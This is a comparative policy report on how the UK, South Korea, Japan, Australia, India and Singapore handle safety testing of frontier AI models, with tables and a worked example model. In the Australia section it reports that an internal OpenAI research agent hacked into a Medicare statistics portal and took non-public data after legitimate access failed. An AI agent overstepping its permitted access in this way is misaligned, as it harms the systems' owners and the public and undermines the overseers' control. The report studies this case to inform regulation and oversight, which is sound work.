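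British law also has limited reach, because most leading developers are based in the United States or China. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, but that would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. If the US government forbade a company to share a model, a British duty to share it might keep the model out of Britain. The government's preference for an international agreement therefore makes sense. However, the G20 summit that is supposed to adopt the compact is in November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

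AISI's own assessment makes the wait harder to defend. In a letter that Burnham cited on 30 November, the institute wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham responded with a new cabinet committee on AI and offered developers independent evaluation by AISI. The Budget had also put another £500 million into a package that includes frontier testing and cyber defences. More money lets the institute test more thoroughly, but it can test only the models it receives.

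Developers sometimes delay work on their models voluntarily. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety (WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). Nobody in Britain could have ordered that delay or can order a competitor to match it.

The case for requiring developers to provide access and report incidents is stronger than the case for leaving both voluntary. A requirement would add little work for developers that already cooperate, and it would stop others from gaining an advantage by refusing. It would also meet the condition that Sunak's government set, since events in September showed that AISI cannot count on voluntary access. A power to prohibit a release needs more preparation. Ministers would first have to decide which test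 results are unacceptable, and AISI's letter suggests that there is less scientific basis for this decision than the committee's proposal requires.

### The example model in Britain

The example model's developer can open its hosted service in Britain next month without a safety evaluation. Neither the model's training compute nor the developer's revenue triggers a British duty to test. Existing laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, may apply once people use the service, but none requires the developer to find out beforehand whether the model can help with a cyberattack.

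AISI would probably ask to test a model of this size. If the developer agreed, the institute might have a few days or most of the month, depending on what the two sides negotiated. If the testers found a serious danger, the developer could postpone the launch, add safeguards or launch as planned. An American developer might also have to consider whether the US government wanted to see the model first.

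The developer could later publish the weights without asking AISI again. The business committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases among the ten gaps it identifies, and its proposal would allow a regulator to prohibit the publication. For now, AISI could test the downloadable version without permission only after its public release.

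## Promotion and safety in one law in South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan each have a single law that both promotes the AI industry and addresses AI's risks. Both laws require the government to write a national AI plan. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks. It does not tie this work to a release date, and its fines are very small. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 calls for companies to cooperate with the government and has no fines.

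### The Korean act and its national plan

In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the Korean act's purpose clause covers human rights, dignity and quality of life as well as national competitiveness. Two days before the act took effect, Kim Kyeong-man, who heads AI policy at the Ministry of Science and ICT, told reporters that more than 80 percent of its provisions promote the AI industry, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026).

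Counting 80 percent of the South Korean law as promotion is generous. The law has 46 articles, according to the official English headings from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), and 17 of them are in the chapter on technology and industry. The share reaches 80 percent only if promotion covers everything except companies' duties, investigations and penalties, including the article on the AI Safety Institute.

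South Korea's science minister must present a national plan every three years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). The current plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), covers 2026 to 2028 and aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. The presidential council on AI strategy drafted it over three months and about 100 meetings. The plan has twelve areas, including computing infrastructure, talent, AI models, defence and culture. None has safety or testing in its title, although the act itself requires testing. The closest is "AI regulatory innovation", a phrase that in Korean policy usually means removing obstacles to business.

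### Which models the Korean duty covers

Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three sets of rules in the act. Providers of generative AI must tell users about it and label its output. Operators of "high-impact" AI, used in areas such as energy, health care and hiring, have broader duties. Article 32 sets safety requirements for frontier models.

The legislature left the compute threshold to a decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). This is ten times the EU's figure and about the same as California's. The rule applies only if the developer also used the most advanced technology and the model risks a widespread and serious effect on people's basic rights (ZDNet Korea, *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"*, 2026). This is partly circular, because a developer can hardly judge the effect on people without first assessing the model.

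In January 2026 the ministry said that no model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria. Kim described the duty as a precaution against much more powerful future systems. The ministry's claim is hard to reconcile with the International AI Safety Report's estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. The ministry may have relied on the other two conditions, or it may not have known the figures, which developers rarely publish. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra make the claim harder to defend, but the ministry does not appear to have named a covered model since.

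South Korean officials called the safety duty for frontier AI a world first, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. However, the EU's duties for the most capable models and California's law were already in force.

### What a covered developer must do

A covered developer must identify, assess and reduce risks across the model's life cycle. It must also set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science minister. BSA, a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, sets out these duties in *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026).

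The life cycle includes development and training, so a developer that first considers risk after launch has not complied with the law. But as BSA describes it, the duty does not require the developer to submit its results before release, wait for the minister's reply, or withhold a model that exceeds a set level of danger.

The act does require a check before launch, but only for high-impact AI. According to Mondaq's *South Korea's New AI Basic Act*, a company must decide whether its product is in this category before offering it, and can ask the ministry for confirmation. The ministry has 30 days to answer and can take another 30. Officials say the category covers only systems that work without human intervention, and have given highly automated cars as the one likely example. A general chatbot would not qualify, even if it could provide detailed information about weapons.

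In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a notice explaining how to carry out the Article 32 duty. The draft would require a company to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it and to send a second report within seven days of the first. The company would have 15 days for a final report on the cause, the harm and how to prevent a repeat. The 24-hour deadline is shorter than the usual one in New York or California.

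The draft would also cover more kinds of incident than California's law. An incident would include any case in which a malfunction harmed someone's life or body or violated their fundamental rights. BSA notes that fundamental rights under the Korean constitution include privacy and property. The attack on Hugging Face, which California's emergency office considered too minor to report, might therefore count in South Korea. BSA wants a narrower definition, limited to harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage. It warns that if companies must report every risk that materialises, they may assess fewer risks. That could happen, but a definition limited to severe harm would probably leave the same gap as California's law.

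The draft notice would also apply to a company that modifies someone else's model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9×10^25 FLOP and a customer reaches the threshold by adding 10^25 FLOP of further training. If this counted as a "substantial modification", the customer would have the full duty and the original developer none. BSA objects that the customer cannot inspect the original training data or evaluation results. The objection is sound, but the problem would affect few companies, because that much extra training would take 50,000 chips nearly six days. The ministry could solve it by requiring the original developer to share its test results.

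BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice because a working group launched in March 2026 was still reviewing the act. The group was expected to consider whether a compute threshold is still suitable and which companies should have the duty. Postponing the notice would save companies from preparing twice, but it would leave them without detailed instructions for a duty that is already in force.

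### Fines, the grace period and the Korean institute

A company that breaks the act first receives a corrective order. The ministry can fine the company only if it ignores the order, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. That is about 0.004 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. California's maximum is about 50 times as high. A large developer would probably worry more about its relations with the ministry and its reputation with Korean customers than about the fine.

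The government has suspended even these fines for at least a year from January 2026, and may extend the period. The ministry makes exceptions for cases such as deaths and serious human rights violations. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, likewise describes investigations and fines as deferred in 2026 except for serious harm. During the grace period, then, a developer that skipped its risk assessment would probably be fined only if someone had already been hurt. The guide still advises American companies to check their compliance before launch.

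The Korean AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, more than a year before the act took effect, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The act gave the institute a legal basis and a role in assessing safety and trustworthiness. In October 2026, *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026) described the institute as still building a national system for safety evaluations. Private firms in South Korea also offer tailored tests and red teaming.

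South Korea's institute has staff who could test a frontier model or judge a developer's assessment. But developers send their results to the minister, and the safety duty does not require them to give the institute a model. A separate article of the act provides support for safety verification and certification, which companies can use if they want an outside check.

### Complaints from both sides in South Korea

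Start-ups complained that the act was vague and came too early. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) cites a Startup Alliance survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, in which 98 percent had no system for complying with the act and nearly half said they did not know its details. The alliance's co-head, Lim Jung-wook, asked why South Korea had to be first.

In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the Washington think tank ITIF praises the act's support for data and adoption but criticises its compute threshold as blunt. It also thinks companies would spend too much effort on reporting procedures, and prefers rules based on how systems perform. But to apply such rules to frontier models, regulators would still need a first filter, such as compute, to decide which models to test.

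Civil society groups made the opposite complaint, calling the regulation "virtually non-existent" when the ministry published its draft decree in November 2025, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). Many critics thought the definition of the AI systems subject to safety duties was far too narrow.

The ministry told industry that it would follow a principle of "minimum regulation" and offer advice during the grace period. It estimated that the act covered about 1,800 of the country's 2,500 AI companies, the broadcaster SBS reported, but practically no model was large enough for the frontier duty to apply. Kim conceded that the law was not perfect and said legislators had meant to get it started and improve it along the way.

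These replies address the start-ups' concerns better than those of civil society. Few start-ups could afford to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, so the safety duty does not burden them, although the labelling rules may. But the duty cannot reveal dangers before release if it covers no model. The critics' phrase is too harsh for the act as a whole, which has working rules on labels, but it was a fair description of the act's provisions for frontier models in January 2026.

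Government support for the AI industry continued to grow during the act's first year. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes amendments due to take effect on 21 July that would, among other things, identify AI products to be given preference in public purchasing. In September the ministry was revising its guidelines on high-impact AI to reduce confusion. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the newspaper Seoul Shinmun that South Korea could not risk slowing down and needed responsible development instead.

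The confusion continued into November. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports criticism that companies still could not tell who had which duties. Critics also said the law lacked adequate procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident.

### Japan's act and its two plans

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. According to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, the act mainly sets principles and basic policies and has no monetary penalties. Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government's AI measures. If a company acts improperly, the government may publish information about the case, including the company's name, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. Bad publicity can matter to a company that wants Japanese customers, but it usually comes after the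 harm.

The act also requires the government to adopt a Basic Plan. The Cabinet approved the first on 23 December 2025, aiming to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", according to the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025). To ease public concern about AI, the plan called for more staff at the Japan AI Safety Institute, Adnkronos' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) reported. A draft had promised to double the institute's staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025).

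Less than seven months later, the government replaced the plan because AI agents had spread quickly. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) focuses on AI for particular industries and on robots and other machines. It warns that Japan fell further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment in 2025. It describes AI risks as "considerably more complex and serious" than before, and mentions agents that find and exploit software vulnerabilities by themselves.

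The second plan gives the Japanese institute a more active role with frontier models. The institute is to evaluate them "proactively" to deter threats to national security, and to assess how well they perform in cybersecurity. The results are meant to improve the government's own rules and guidelines. The plan doesn't specify whether these evaluations must happen before release, and it doesn't give the institute a say in whether a developer may release a model.

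A plan cannot give the institute a legal right to examine an unreleased model, and the act does not fine developers that refuse. The institute must persuade developers to cooperate, much as its British counterpart does. It exchanges views with the British and American institutes, but it would be as vulnerable as Britain was if the US government asked developers to hold models back.

### What Japan expects before a release

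Japanese guidance recommends testing but does not require it before release. In guidelines of 19 December 2025, the government asks companies to ensure "adequate safety", good governance and transparency. The AI Guidelines for Business, which ministries revised in March 2026, are also voluntary.

The Japan AI Safety Institute tries to make such general advice more practical. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists work on evaluation methods and guides among the institute's main activities, and the institute has published guides to safety evaluation and red teaming. Developers can use these guides to plan their tests, but they don't have to reach a pass mark or send anyone the results.

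The clearest expectation of safety testing comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan led in 2023 as chair of the G7 group of large economies. Its code of conduct recommends that developers of advanced AI identify and reduce risks before and during deployment, and that they use both internal and independent external testing. The code covers frontier models more directly than the AI Promotion Act does but, like the Act, it is voluntary.

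The second plan's approach to governance makes a strict pre-release rule less likely. Under the plan, all organisations should try AI first, learn from mistakes and work in a "perpetual beta", a beta being an unfinished version of software that users try out. This approach works well for an office assistant whose errors are easy to correct, but it suits downloadable weights poorly because nobody can recall them.

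Japan's second plan calls for a continuing review of the country's AI rules, including the AI Promotion Act itself, because of frontier models. It also calls for technical standards and better management inside organisations, on the grounds that government systems alone cannot make AI trustworthy. The review could lead to a binding duty, but the plan does not commit the government to one.

### Why the two laws have different force

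The answers to the six questions show how much depends on Article 32 of the Korean act.

| Question | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | 10^26 FLOP or more, advanced technology and a risk of widespread serious harm | No legal threshold |
| Who tests? | The developer, or a company that substantially modifies a model | The developer if it chooses; the safety institute if it gets access |
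| When, and with what access? | Across the life cycle, with no set date before release | As the developer decides or agrees |
| Against what standard? | A ministry notice, in draft in August 2026; no known pass mark | Voluntary guides without a pass mark |
| What follows a failure? | The developer must reduce the risk, but need not wait for approval | Possibly official advice or publicity |
| With what legal force? | A statutory duty, with small fines after the grace period | A duty to cooperate, without fines |

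South Korea and Japan each have a central body for AI policy, a national plan and a safety institute. But the Korean legislature also imposed a duty on developers and left the details to a decree and a notice. The ministry can therefore lower the threshold or demand better tests without a new act, while Japan would first have to create such a duty.

Mok attributes the Korean approach partly to politics. He argues that after South Korea hosted an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, its politicians wanted to act quickly and be at the forefront. Mok is a critic of the act, but his explanation fits officials' pride in being first. Economic ambition explains less, since South Korea and Japan both want to catch up with the United States and China.

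South Korea's law includes a testing duty, but combining promotion and safety in one law may have helped to keep that duty weak. The science ministry supports the industry, so it has an interest in not scaring companies away, and it also receives developers' safety results and decides how long the grace period lasts. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the European Commission also promotes AI and supervises developers, yet it can impose far larger fines. The size of the penalties and the clarity of the duty probably matter more than whether they appear in the same law as subsidies.

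### The example model in South Korea and Japan

The example model's training compute is twice South Korea's threshold. Article 32 applies if the model also meets the other two conditions, which is likely for a frontier model that could help with serious cyberattacks. The developer would then have to assess and reduce the risks, set up an incident system and report the results to the minister, but could still launch the model next month without approval.

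If the example developer skipped the assessment and launched before 22 January 2027, the grace period would normally protect it from a fine. After that, it could be fined up to 30 million won, but only if it ignored an order. It would also have to tell users that they are dealing with generative AI. A developer without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it has worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $681 million), Korean sales of at least 10 billion won or a million daily Korean users. With revenue a little above $500 million, the example developer might not need one at first.

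The duty to consider a model's whole life cycle should include the later publication of its weights and how easily its refusals can be removed. The draft notice is less clear about users who modify the published model. It would shift the duty to a company whose changes bring a model within the rules, but this model would already be within them. The original developer might therefore remain responsible for a model it could no longer control, which is another point BSA wants the ministry to settle.

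In Japan, the developer could launch the hosted service next month without a test or a report. It would have good reason to follow the institute's guides and offer access if asked, especially if it hoped to sell to the government, which has already given 180,000 employees access to AI. It would face no fine for declining. It could also publish the weights without a further check, and the second plan supports an AI industry that includes open-weight models.

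## Australia, India and Singapore

Australia, India and Singapore mostly use frontier models built in the United States and China, although India and Singapore also fund models for their own languages. None of the three has a frontier developer to regulate, so their governments can set conditions for foreign companies or rely on tests that others run. Australia's government left mandatory rules for AI out of its national plan in December 2025, then promised some within a year. India asked companies to get permission for under-tested models in March 2024 and dropped the request two weeks later. Singapore builds testing tools that companies can choose to use.

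### Australia's plan without guardrails

In 2024 Australia's industry department was consulting on ten "mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. They were meant to ensure that such AI is tested, transparent and subject to accountability mechanisms (Parliament of Australia, *Policy and regulatory environment*). A Senate inquiry that year called for a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI that would also cover general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT (iTnews, *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*).

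Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended against mandatory AI guardrails in August 2025. It feared that they would discourage innovation and preferred to rely on existing laws that apply to any technology, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026).

The government followed the commission's approach in its National AI Plan of December 2025. The plan's chapter on safety, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, does not mention the guardrails. Existing laws "remain the foundation", each regulator deals with AI in its own field, and businesses get voluntary guidance. Laws such as consumer protections apply to AI products as they do to other goods, but they mostly deal with a product's effects on the people who use it. The chapter does not assign anyone to examine frontier models before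 release.

The main new body in the plan is an AI Safety Institute, which opened in early 2026. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, by the ministers Ayres and Charlton, says the institute's purpose is to evaluate emerging AI capabilities, share information and support timely action. The institute studies "upstream" risks, which come from a model's abilities and training, and "downstream" harms to people who use AI systems. It advises ministers and regulators, but the plan gives it no power to demand a model from a developer or to delay a launch.

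The government wrote in the same chapter that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

### The reversal and the Medicare breach

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory "Australian AI Standards" on 15 July 2026, with legislation to follow early in 2027. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate the standards. White & Case call the mandatory standards a reversal of the earlier policy, but the details in their account concern data centres, which must pay for new power supplies and use less water, and artists' control over work used to train AI.

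A week later, ministers listed their priorities for AI safety. Henry Fraser, of the law school at Queensland University of Technology, names five, which include a digital duty of care, privacy reform and safety at work but not the testing of frontier models.

By then an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, but the government did not know. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released in November. On 19 June the agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health statistics agency, it hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later reported no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

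OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only on 19 September, the day a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had involved the institute.

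The July announcement came two months before the government learned of the breach, so the breach cannot have prompted it. The breach does help explain why the plans then grew to include independent evaluation. In a letter of 12 October, a parliamentary committee cited the breach and recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory incident reports.

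On 10 November Albanese promised mandatory safeguards for AI companies and a regulator to enforce them (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). Other incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, put pressure on the government.

### What the Australian law might require

So far, the Australian government has set out its proposed duties for frontier AI companies only in a joint media release by four ministers, *Strengthening Australia against AI-driven cyber incidents*, with no draft bill. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties. Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards.

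| Question | What the government has announced | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | The "most sophisticated models at the cutting edge" | Any threshold of compute, ability or revenue |
| Who tests? | Independent evaluators; officials have named the AI Safety Institute | Whether a private evaluator or a foreign institute would do |
| When, and with what access? | Security controls at every stage of development and deployment | Whether evaluation must come before release, and how deep it goes |
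| Against what standard? | Published company frameworks and standards that the government can update | What counts as a "serious risk" |
| What follows a failure? | Companies must manage serious risks | Whether anyone could delay or stop a release |
| With what legal force? | A statute, a regulator and "significant penalties" | The size of the penalties and the starting date |

The timing of testing will determine whether the law would help in a case like the Medicare breach. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A test shortly before a public launch could have come too late, because the company was already running the agent with internet access. The proposed duty to maintain security controls during development fits the case better, if someone outside the company can check those controls.

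The parliamentary committee tried to fill this gap in its final report, which has 46 recommendations. It wants evaluators to work inside the companies with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). These evaluators could see how a company isolates its agents during training, which they could not learn by sending prompts to a finished model from outside. The committee also wants to limit how regulators use information from mandatory incident reports to impose penalties, so that companies have less reason to hide problems. The government can reject these recommendations.

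The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a separate review by its agencies. One is to consider a new crime of "failure to prevent", which would apply to a company that failed to take reasonable precautions and whose model then did harm (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). This would give developers a reason to test even where no rule required it, though they would not know in advance what a court would consider reasonable. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find capable evaluators. The safety institute is less than a year old, so the government could gain a legal right to test models before it has the people to do so.

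Mayger (2026) reported in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that the government was still writing the legislation in November. The December 2025 plan therefore remains the latest national plan, but it is a misleading guide to where policy is heading.

### India's two weeks of permission

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent an advisory to internet platforms. The ministry asked them to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to users in India, to label the output as possibly unreliable, and to report within 15 days on what they had done. About a week earlier, an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi from Google's Gemini chatbot had angered officials.

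On paper, the advisory's permission requirement was stricter than anything in the American or British strategies, because a company would have had to wait for an official's consent. But the ministry did not explain how much testing was enough, which tests counted, who would judge the results or how long a decision would take. A developer could also judge its own model reliable and conclude that it needed no permission.

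The legal basis was also weak. The ministry relied on rules that require platforms to act with due diligence over unlawful content but contain no procedure for approving an AI model. After protests from founders and investors, the responsible minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that the request was aimed at large platforms and not at start-ups, although the advisory did not make that distinction.

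The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. The new version dropped the request for permission and the report. It kept the label, so a platform could offer an under-tested model if it warned users that the answers might be wrong. Such a warning helps someone who might otherwise trust a false medical answer, but it doesn't stop a user from getting accurate help with a cyberattack.

### The IndiaAI Mission and the 2025 guidelines

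Between the two advisories, on 7 March 2024, the Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth 10,372 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), or about $1.25 billion. Its seven parts include computing power, data, skills, money for start-ups and "Safe and Trusted AI". The government set aside about 4,563 crore rupees for computing power and about 20 crore, or 0.2 percent of the total, for safe and trusted AI. That would be a small sum for a single frontier testing programme, and the government also intended it to fund research projects on subjects such as bias and explainability.

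India's government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, as a network of universities and other research bodies. Such a network can draw on experts in India's many languages, in which a foreign developer may have tested its safeguards only lightly. It is less suited to urgent work on a secret model, because each additional partner increases the risk of a leak.

India's AI Governance Guidelines followed in November 2025. Hill (2025) describes their purpose as encouraging responsible adoption. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", and they concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage. The guidelines list loss of control and threats to national security among the risks, and make the safety institute responsible for research, risk assessment and testing. They also propose a national database of AI incidents. They rely on existing laws and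 voluntary measures, so a company can release a frontier model without sending it to the institute.

The guidelines are far more careful than the first advisory, naming institutions and covering a wider range of risks, but they place fewer demands on developers about to launch. India's experience suggests that a government can withdraw a demand for approval very quickly if it has not first decided which test to use, who will run it and what legal power supports the demand.

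### Singapore's testing tools

Singapore published its National AI Strategy 2.0 in December 2023. It lists 15 actions for the following three to five years, including adding computing power and increasing the number of AI practitioners to 15,000. The government also wants companies and users to trust AI made or used in Singapore, and treats testing mainly as a way to earn that trust. It helps developers with testing, but the strategy does not require testing before release.

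Singapore's best-known tool is AI Verify, which the government introduced in 2022 and released as open-source software in 2023. A company runs it on its own systems to test a model's fairness, its robustness (whether it still works when the input changes) and how well people can explain its results. The company also answers questions about its procedures and supplies documents as evidence. The process produces a report but sets no pass mark. The first version worked with models that sort or predict, such as one that scores loan applications, and could not test a chatbot.

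Project Moonshot, released in 2024, extended the approach to large language models. The user connects a model and chooses sets of questions, and the software sends the questions to the model and scores its answers. Moonshot also supports red teaming by people or programs.

Moonshot normally has only black-box access to a model, as do most buyers of foreign models. A Singaporean bank can use it to compare two chatbots before choosing one, but not to find an ability that the developer trained a model to conceal.

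In February 2025 Singapore began the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn how to test generative AI in real use. It paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that were using generative AI applications, including a hospital that used one to summarise medical reports. Each pair decided which risks mattered for the application, then designed and ran tests.

The participants found that ready-made test data rarely suited the application, so people and AI models had to write realistic and difficult cases. Checking only the final answer was often not enough, because errors could arise earlier, such as when the system looked up the wrong document. AI models could grade large numbers of answers, but people had to check the grades.

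These findings apply to products built on a model. A hospital's summary tool can pass every relevant test even if the underlying model would help someone attack a computer network, because the tool's testers had no reason to check for that. In July 2025 the government turned the pilot into a permanent Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also covers AI agents. Joining is voluntary, and the sandbox mainly helps companies find a tester and get advice, whereas a sandbox usually lets companies try a product under relaxed rules.

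### What an importing country can demand

Control over market access is the strongest means of influence, and the EU already uses it. Australia's proposed duties would apply to frontier companies that want to operate there. Because the duties would bind the company as well as its products, they could cover work on unreleased models in California. However, Australia's small market limits its influence. If Australia brings in 2 percent of the example developer's $500 million in revenue, or $10 million a year, the developer would probably accept an evaluation that costs it $1 million. But if the evaluation would expose trade secrets that it values at far more than $10 million, the developer might leave Australia or launch there months later than elsewhere.

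India can offer AI companies many more users than Australia or Singapore can, which makes its decision to withdraw the request in 2024 more striking. The request's failure is weak evidence of what a better-prepared rule could achieve there.

A country can also set conditions for companies that use data centres on its territory. The Australian committee wants companies that train new models in Australia to give security agencies early access to them. Data centres are harder to move than sales offices, so a developer that has already built one has a strong reason to comply. The condition has no effect if no frontier developer trains models in Australia, and a strict version may deter developers from coming.

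Governments can require test results for the AI models they buy without passing a new law. Australia already has security requirements for how federal bodies authorise AI systems. Developers value government contracts partly because other customers trust a product that the state uses. But contract conditions cover only what the government buys, so a developer can still offer a model to everyone else without testing it.

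Governments reduce the burden of testing when they share it. In 2025 Singapore's AI safety institute led an exercise with partners including Australia, Japan, Kenya and Britain. They tested two models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. The safeguards' effectiveness varied with the language and the type of harm, and AI graders were more reliable in some languages than in others. No single institute could easily have staffed such a test. However, both models had open weights, so the partners did not need permission to test them, and the tests took place after release.

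When a model is unreleased, a small country may do better to rely on a government that already has access to it. The Australian committee suggests that companies training models offshore could meet its requirements through the international network of safety institutes, which would spare them from repeating the same test in every country. But the British institute depends on voluntary cooperation, as the Society for Computers & Law notes, and temporarily lost access to American models in September 2026. According to Piper Alderman, the committee also recorded evidence that export controls and suppliers' decisions can cut off access even between close allies.

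A country like Australia would therefore do better to make market access depend on other governments' tests. The law would require the developer to obtain an evaluation from an institute that Australia recognises. If the US government or the developer then withheld the model from that institute, the developer would have no report and could not yet offer the model in Australia. This would protect the public from an untested service, although Australian firms and agencies might wait longer for tools that help them repair their own software. The law would not stop an agent abroad from attacking an Australian website.

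### The example model in the three countries

The developer of the example model could launch its hosted service in Australia next month without a safety evaluation, because the government does not expect to introduce its bill until early 2027. Consumer and privacy laws would still apply to the service. If Parliament later passed the announced duties, the developer would probably have to allow an evaluation, since a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP is likely to count as frontier AI under most definitions.

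In India, the advisory of 15 March 2024 would ask the developer to label the model if it was under-tested or unreliable, but would not require the developer to wait for permission. The 2025 guidelines would encourage the developer to assess risks and cooperate with the safety institute. In Singapore, the developer could test the model with Moonshot within the month. The sandbox would be more useful to a bank or hospital that later built a product on the model.

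None of these Indian and Singaporean documents would require a further test before the developer published the weights. The Australian proposal may also leave a gap. A company that sells a hosted service to Australians clearly operates in Australia, but a company that only posts the weights on a foreign website might argue that it does not. Once the weights were public, all three institutes could examine the model, including versions with its refusals removed, and warn users about what they found.

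## How the countries compare, and how well the strategies foretold the testing

Only China, the EU and South Korea have national rules that require a developer to test an AI model or assess its risks. No AI strategy created any of these duties. The table compares each strategy with the rules in force in early December 2026. It omits bills, drafts and laws that take effect in 2027. A dash marks a question with no known answer in the document.

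| | Which models? | Who tests? | When, and with what access? | Against what standard? | What follows a failure? | With what legal force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China:** plans, 2017–2026 | "AI products and systems" | A state-backed test platform | The whole process, with no date | Subjects such as risk, with no limits | – | Tasks for officials |
| **China:** filing rules | Public services that can shape opinion | The provider, then officials | Before opening, in practice | 31 content risks, with pass marks | Correct the model and test again | Binding; officials can suspend a service |
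| **US:** Action Plan, 2025 | "Frontier" models, undefined | CAISI, with developers | As the partners agree | Named dangers, with no limits | – | Tasks for agencies |
| **US:** federal channel; California's SB 53 | Above a classified cyber threshold; above 10^26 FLOP in California | Federal agencies; the developer in California | Up to 30 days before release to partners; a report by launch in California | Classified benchmarks; the developer's own framework in California | Nothing prescribed; whatever the framework promises in California | None; fines up to $1 million in California |
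| **EU:** two plans, 2025 | Left to the AI Act | – | – | – | – | Funding and tasks for the Commission |
| **EU:** AI Act and code | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | The developer, often with outsiders | Before the model enters the EU market | State of the art, with the developer's own limits | Reduce the risk first; the Commission can restrict the model | Binding; fines up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
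| **UK:** Action Plan, 2025 | – | AISI | – | – | – | Recommendations |
| **UK:** testing by agreement | Those that developers share | AISI | As each developer agrees | AISI's tests, with no pass mark | The developer decides | None |
| **South Korea:** plan, 2026–2028 | – | – | – | – | – | Tasks for ministries |
| **South Korea:** AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP or more, with two further conditions | The developer | Across the life cycle, with no date | No known pass mark | Reduce the risk, without waiting for approval | Binding; fines up to 30 million won, suspended at first |
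| **Japan:** second plan, 2026 | Frontier models | The safety institute | – | – | – | Tasks for the government |
| **Japan:** act and guides | No legal threshold | The developer, or the institute if it gets access | As the developer agrees | Voluntary guides | Possible publicity | A duty to cooperate, without fines |
| **Australia:** plan, 2025 | – | The safety institute | – | – | – | Tasks for agencies |
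| **Australia:** existing laws | – | – | – | – | Remedies after harm | Binding, but with no duty to test models |
| **India:** 2025 guidelines | – | The safety institute | – | – | – | Voluntary |
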